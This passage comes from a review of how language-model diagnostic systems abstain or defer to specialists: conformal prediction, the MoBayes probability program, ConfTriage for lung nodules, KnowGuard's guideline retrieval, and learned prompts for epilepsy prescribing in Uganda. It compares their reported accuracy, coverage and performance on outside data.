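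*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* reports the same problem with a language model, GPT, which read real notes from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. Overall inclusion was above 90%, but it was too low among the survivors, so the group with low inclusion is not always the sick one. Inclusion was low among survivors because the model was overconfident in some of its wrong predictions.

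The remedy is to calculate two cut-offs, one from past patients with the disease and one from past patients without it. "Yes" stays in the set if its score is below the first cut-off, and "no" stays if its score is below the second. Across the 315 combinations, this raised the average share of patients in the rarer class whose set included the correct answer to 92.2%.

For screening, a 90% guarantee among the sick means that on average at most 10% of them get a set without "yes". This limits missed cases if the hospital also follows up every "unsure", but it does not make a firm "yes" reliable. Among 1,000 people, 50 of them sick, a 90% guarantee in each class still allows 95 of the 950 healthy people to get a firm "yes". Even if 45 sick people also got one, only 45 of the 140 firm "yes" answers, or 32%, would be right.

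A separate cut-off for sick patients also requires at least 9 of them for a 90% target and at least 49 for a 98% target. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if every set includes "yes".

### When the patients change

All these guarantees depend on new patients resembling the ones used for calibration. Class-by-class guarantees still hold if only the disease's prevalence changes, because each cut-off depends on one class alone. They can fail if the disease looks different in the new patients or if a new hospital records it differently.

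Conformal prediction can work well when all the patients come from a single source. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* applied it to a conventional classifier for multiple sclerosis, using 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients for calibration. The observed error rate closely followed the rate the researchers had set.

Results from outside data are worse. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a classifier for pancreatic cancer had a target of 95% inclusion but reached only about 85% in a different cohort, even with class-by-class cut-offs and a correction for differences between the patients. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, inclusion held on the original eye images but fell short on two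 outside collections, and in one of them the failures were concentrated in severe disease.

Recalibrating with local cases can restore the guarantee. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalculated the cut-offs from 1,000 labelled outside images and tested them on another 1,000. Inclusion was 90.2% for a target of 90% and 94.6% for a target of 95%. A hospital would need a reference diagnosis for each calibration patient, and getting those diagnoses takes years for a condition like the diabetes in the earlier example.

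### A separate probability model

Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, move the decision from the language model to a separate program. Their system, MoBayes, uses the model only to phrase questions and turn the patient's replies into findings. The program holds a table of how common each disease is and how often it causes each finding. After every reply, it updates the probability of each disease with Bayes' theorem and picks the question expected to reduce the uncertainty most.

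The language model also marks how clear each reply was, with a weight c between 0 and 1. The program then replaces the usual probability of the finding with

c × P(finding given disease) + (1 − c)

Suppose 90% of people with disease A have a fever and 10% of people with disease B do. A clear "yes, I had a fever" has a weight of 1 and multiplies the odds of A over B by 9. "I think so" has a weight of 0.5 and multiplies them by about 1.7 (0.95/0.55).

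After a minimum number of questions, the program names the most probable disease as soon as its probability reaches the cut-off. If no disease reaches the cut-off before the questions run out, the program abstains. The table shows the results for two small language models on 50 simulated patients from DDXPlus, each with one of 49 diseases.

| Cut-off | GPT-5.4-nano: labelled | Of those, right | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: labelled | Of those, right |
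|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78% | 100% | 74% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 86% | 79% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 66% | 88% |
| 95% | 64% | 88% | 58% | 97% |

With Gemini, the 95% cut-off removed 12 of 13 wrong diagnoses and 9 of 37 right ones. With GPT-5.4-nano, it removed 7 of 11 wrong diagnoses and 11 of 39 right ones. The program's probabilities were too high with GPT-5.4-nano, since 4 of the 32 diagnoses to which it assigned a probability of at least 95% were wrong. One likely reason is that the program treats findings as independent once the disease is known, so it counts related symptoms as separate evidence.

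GPT-5.4 working alone gave a diagnosis for 78% of these patients, and 64% of those diagnoses were right. But MoBayes had the list of diseases and statistics from about a million DDXPlus records, and GPT-5.4 had neither. In another test, GPT-5.4 supplied the probabilities for the table and for generating the patients. MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano then ranked the right disease first for 70% of patients, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4 alone and 52% for GPT-5.4-nano alone. Kesmen and colleagues attribute MoBayes's advantage to its design rather than its information. These results support that explanation for the lead over GPT-5.4-nano, but suggest much of the lead over GPT-5.4 came from the statistics.

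The cut-off did not transfer to different patients. At 70%, MoBayes labelled 40% of the patients generated from GPT-5.4's estimates, all correctly. It labelled 44% of the patients generated from Gemini's estimates, but only 68% of those labels were right. Because the abstention rate fell only from 60% to 56%, a hospital that monitored only that rate would have missed the drop in accuracy.

The language model remained a weak point. In about half of the 83 wrong diagnoses across six models, the program had received more than two findings that the patient didn't have, though some of these may have come from the model playing the patient. False findings can push a wrong disease over the cut-off, so a strict cut-off gives limited protection against them. The researchers chose the cut-offs on the same 50 patients they used for the main comparison, and they have not tested MoBayes on real patients.

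### Sending doubtful cases to a specialist system

ConfTriage, described by Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, passes doubtful cases to a program trained for the task. It classifies lung nodules as benign or malignant. A template turns radiologists' ratings of a nodule, with its size and location, into a sentence. A language model reads the sentence and states its confidence, and a two-parameter formula fitted on other patients corrects that number:

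corrected log-odds = A × stated log-odds + B

If the corrected probability of cancer is at most 22% or at least 78%, the final label is the language model's. Otherwise, it comes from Certain-Net, an image classifier.

The researchers tested this on 955 nodules from a public collection of CT scans. The language model decided 76.5% of them.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone | 83.0% |
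| Certain-Net alone | 85.1% |
| ConfTriage | 86.9% |

The gain over Certain-Net is about 17 nodules, and Certain-Net ranked the nodules slightly better (an AUROC of 0.933 against 0.920). The main benefit is that fewer cases need the image classifier. Correcting the confidence contributed to this by raising the share of cases that the language model could decide from 65% to 77%.

Islam and colleagues also calculate an upper limit for the true error rate by adding a margin for chance to the measured rate. With 191 nodules in each round of testing, the margin is 8.9 percentage points, so an average measured error of 13.1% gives a limit of 21.9%. The calculation requires a cut-off fixed in advance, but they chose it using the pooled test predictions, which weakens the guarantee.

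The test also left out the nodules that radiologists had rated as ambiguous, for which deferral matters most. The correct labels were radiologists' ratings of malignancy, not biopsy results, and 55% of the nodules counted as malignant, far more than in screening. ConfTriage's lower cut-off would be dangerous in screening, because it can label a nodule benign when the probability of cancer is 20%. With the penalties used in the previous section, a model should answer "no" only when that probability is below 2%.

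### Looking for evidence first

KnowGuard, the system that Dang and colleagues built on GPT-4, searches medical guidelines before deciding whether to keep asking questions. It stores facts from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines as a network of linked terms, such as a drug and its side effects. After each reply, it looks up related facts and ranks them by relevance to the patient. GPT-4 reads the highest-ranked facts and either asks another question or gives a diagnosis.

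The researchers turned 3,061 examination cases into conversations with a simulated patient. On average across three sets of cases, KnowGuard was right 3.93 percentage points more often than a version of GPT-4 that decided each time whether to answer, and it needed 7.27 fewer rounds.

| Case set | GPT-4 deciding by itself | KnowGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AfriMedQA | 64.6%, 13.8 rounds | 73.2%, 5.3 rounds |
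| MedQA | 72.9%, 13.0 rounds | 74.1%, 5.4 rounds |
| CRAFT-MD | 70.0%, 12.2 rounds | 72.0%, 6.5 rounds |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from AfriMedQA. The reduction in rounds depends on the comparison, because this version of GPT-4 also explained its decisions and combined several attempts, which made its conversations much longer. When neither system had those additions, KnowGuard used about three fewer rounds and was 4.5 points more accurate.

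Extra evidence can also make a model stop too soon. When the researchers gave GPT-4 retrieved text without the network or the ranking, it asked fewer questions on all three sets, and its accuracy on CRAFT-MD fell from 65.4% to 62.7%. In this study, "abstaining" means asking another question, and the results do not show how often the model should have referred a patient to a doctor without giving a diagnosis.

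### Deferring when learned prompts disagree

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used real clinic notes on children with epilepsy in Uganda. The system predicts which drugs the doctor prescribed, not whether the child has epilepsy, but its way of abstaining could also work for a yes-or-no label.

The open model gpt-oss-120b first read the notes of 50 patients and suggested three drug regimens for each visit. It compared them with the actual prescription, recorded its errors, and updated its prompt with lessons that recurred across visits. After 15 rounds, the researchers kept the five prompts that did best on 20 other patients.

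For a new visit, the model runs all five prompts. For each prompt, a regimen gets 0.85 points if the model ranks it first, 0.11 if second and 0.04 if third. The regimen's confidence is the weighted average of its points over the prompts. With equal weights, a regimen ranked first on four prompts and second on one has a confidence of 0.70. The clinic defers visits with low confidence to a specialist.

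| Visits kept | Matched the doctor, cohort A | Matched the doctor, cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 25% | 96% | 99% |
| Most confident 50% | 90% | 95% |
| All | 70% | 75% |

The prompts were learned only from cohort A, and the researchers collected cohort B independently, so the cohort B result is an outside test. Deferring half of cohort B's visits removed about nine-tenths of the mismatches, but in about 55% of the deferred visits the model's prediction would have matched the doctor's. Two other ways of weighting the prompts worked about equally well, so the signal doesn't depend much on the exact formula.

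A match shows that the model predicted local practice, but the treatment may not have been the best one, because shortages and prices also influence practice. The model was much better at predicting single drugs than combinations, so many of the visits with confident predictions were probably the simpler ones. All five prompts also used the same model and the same 50 patients, and they can all produce the same wrong answer. Rajesh and colleagues chose the thresholds after the fact and do not consider the rule ready for use.

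### How the methods compare

| Method | Data needed beyond the model | Share of cases labelled | Test on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of 4 or 5 | None | 96–99% | None |
| Conformal prediction | Past patients with known diagnoses | 27% for preterm birth | Missed its target in two diseases |
| MoBayes | Table of diseases and findings | 58–100% with Gemini, depending on the cut-off | Accuracy fell on patients from another model |
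| ConfTriage | Rated nodules and a trained image classifier | 76.5% by the language model, the rest by the classifier | None |
| KnowGuard | Medical guidelines | Not reported | None |
| Learned prompts | 70 local patients | 50%, with 90–95% matching the doctor | Held up in a second cohort |

The shares cannot be used to rank the methods because the tasks differ too much. Choosing among 49 simulated diseases is harder than sorting nodules that radiologists have already described, and prescribing is a different task from diagnosing.

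The language-model tests on intensive-care notes, lung nodules and epilepsy used existing records of real patients, while researchers have tested MoBayes and KnowGuard only on simulated patients. No patient's care in these studies therefore depended on whether the system answered or abstained.
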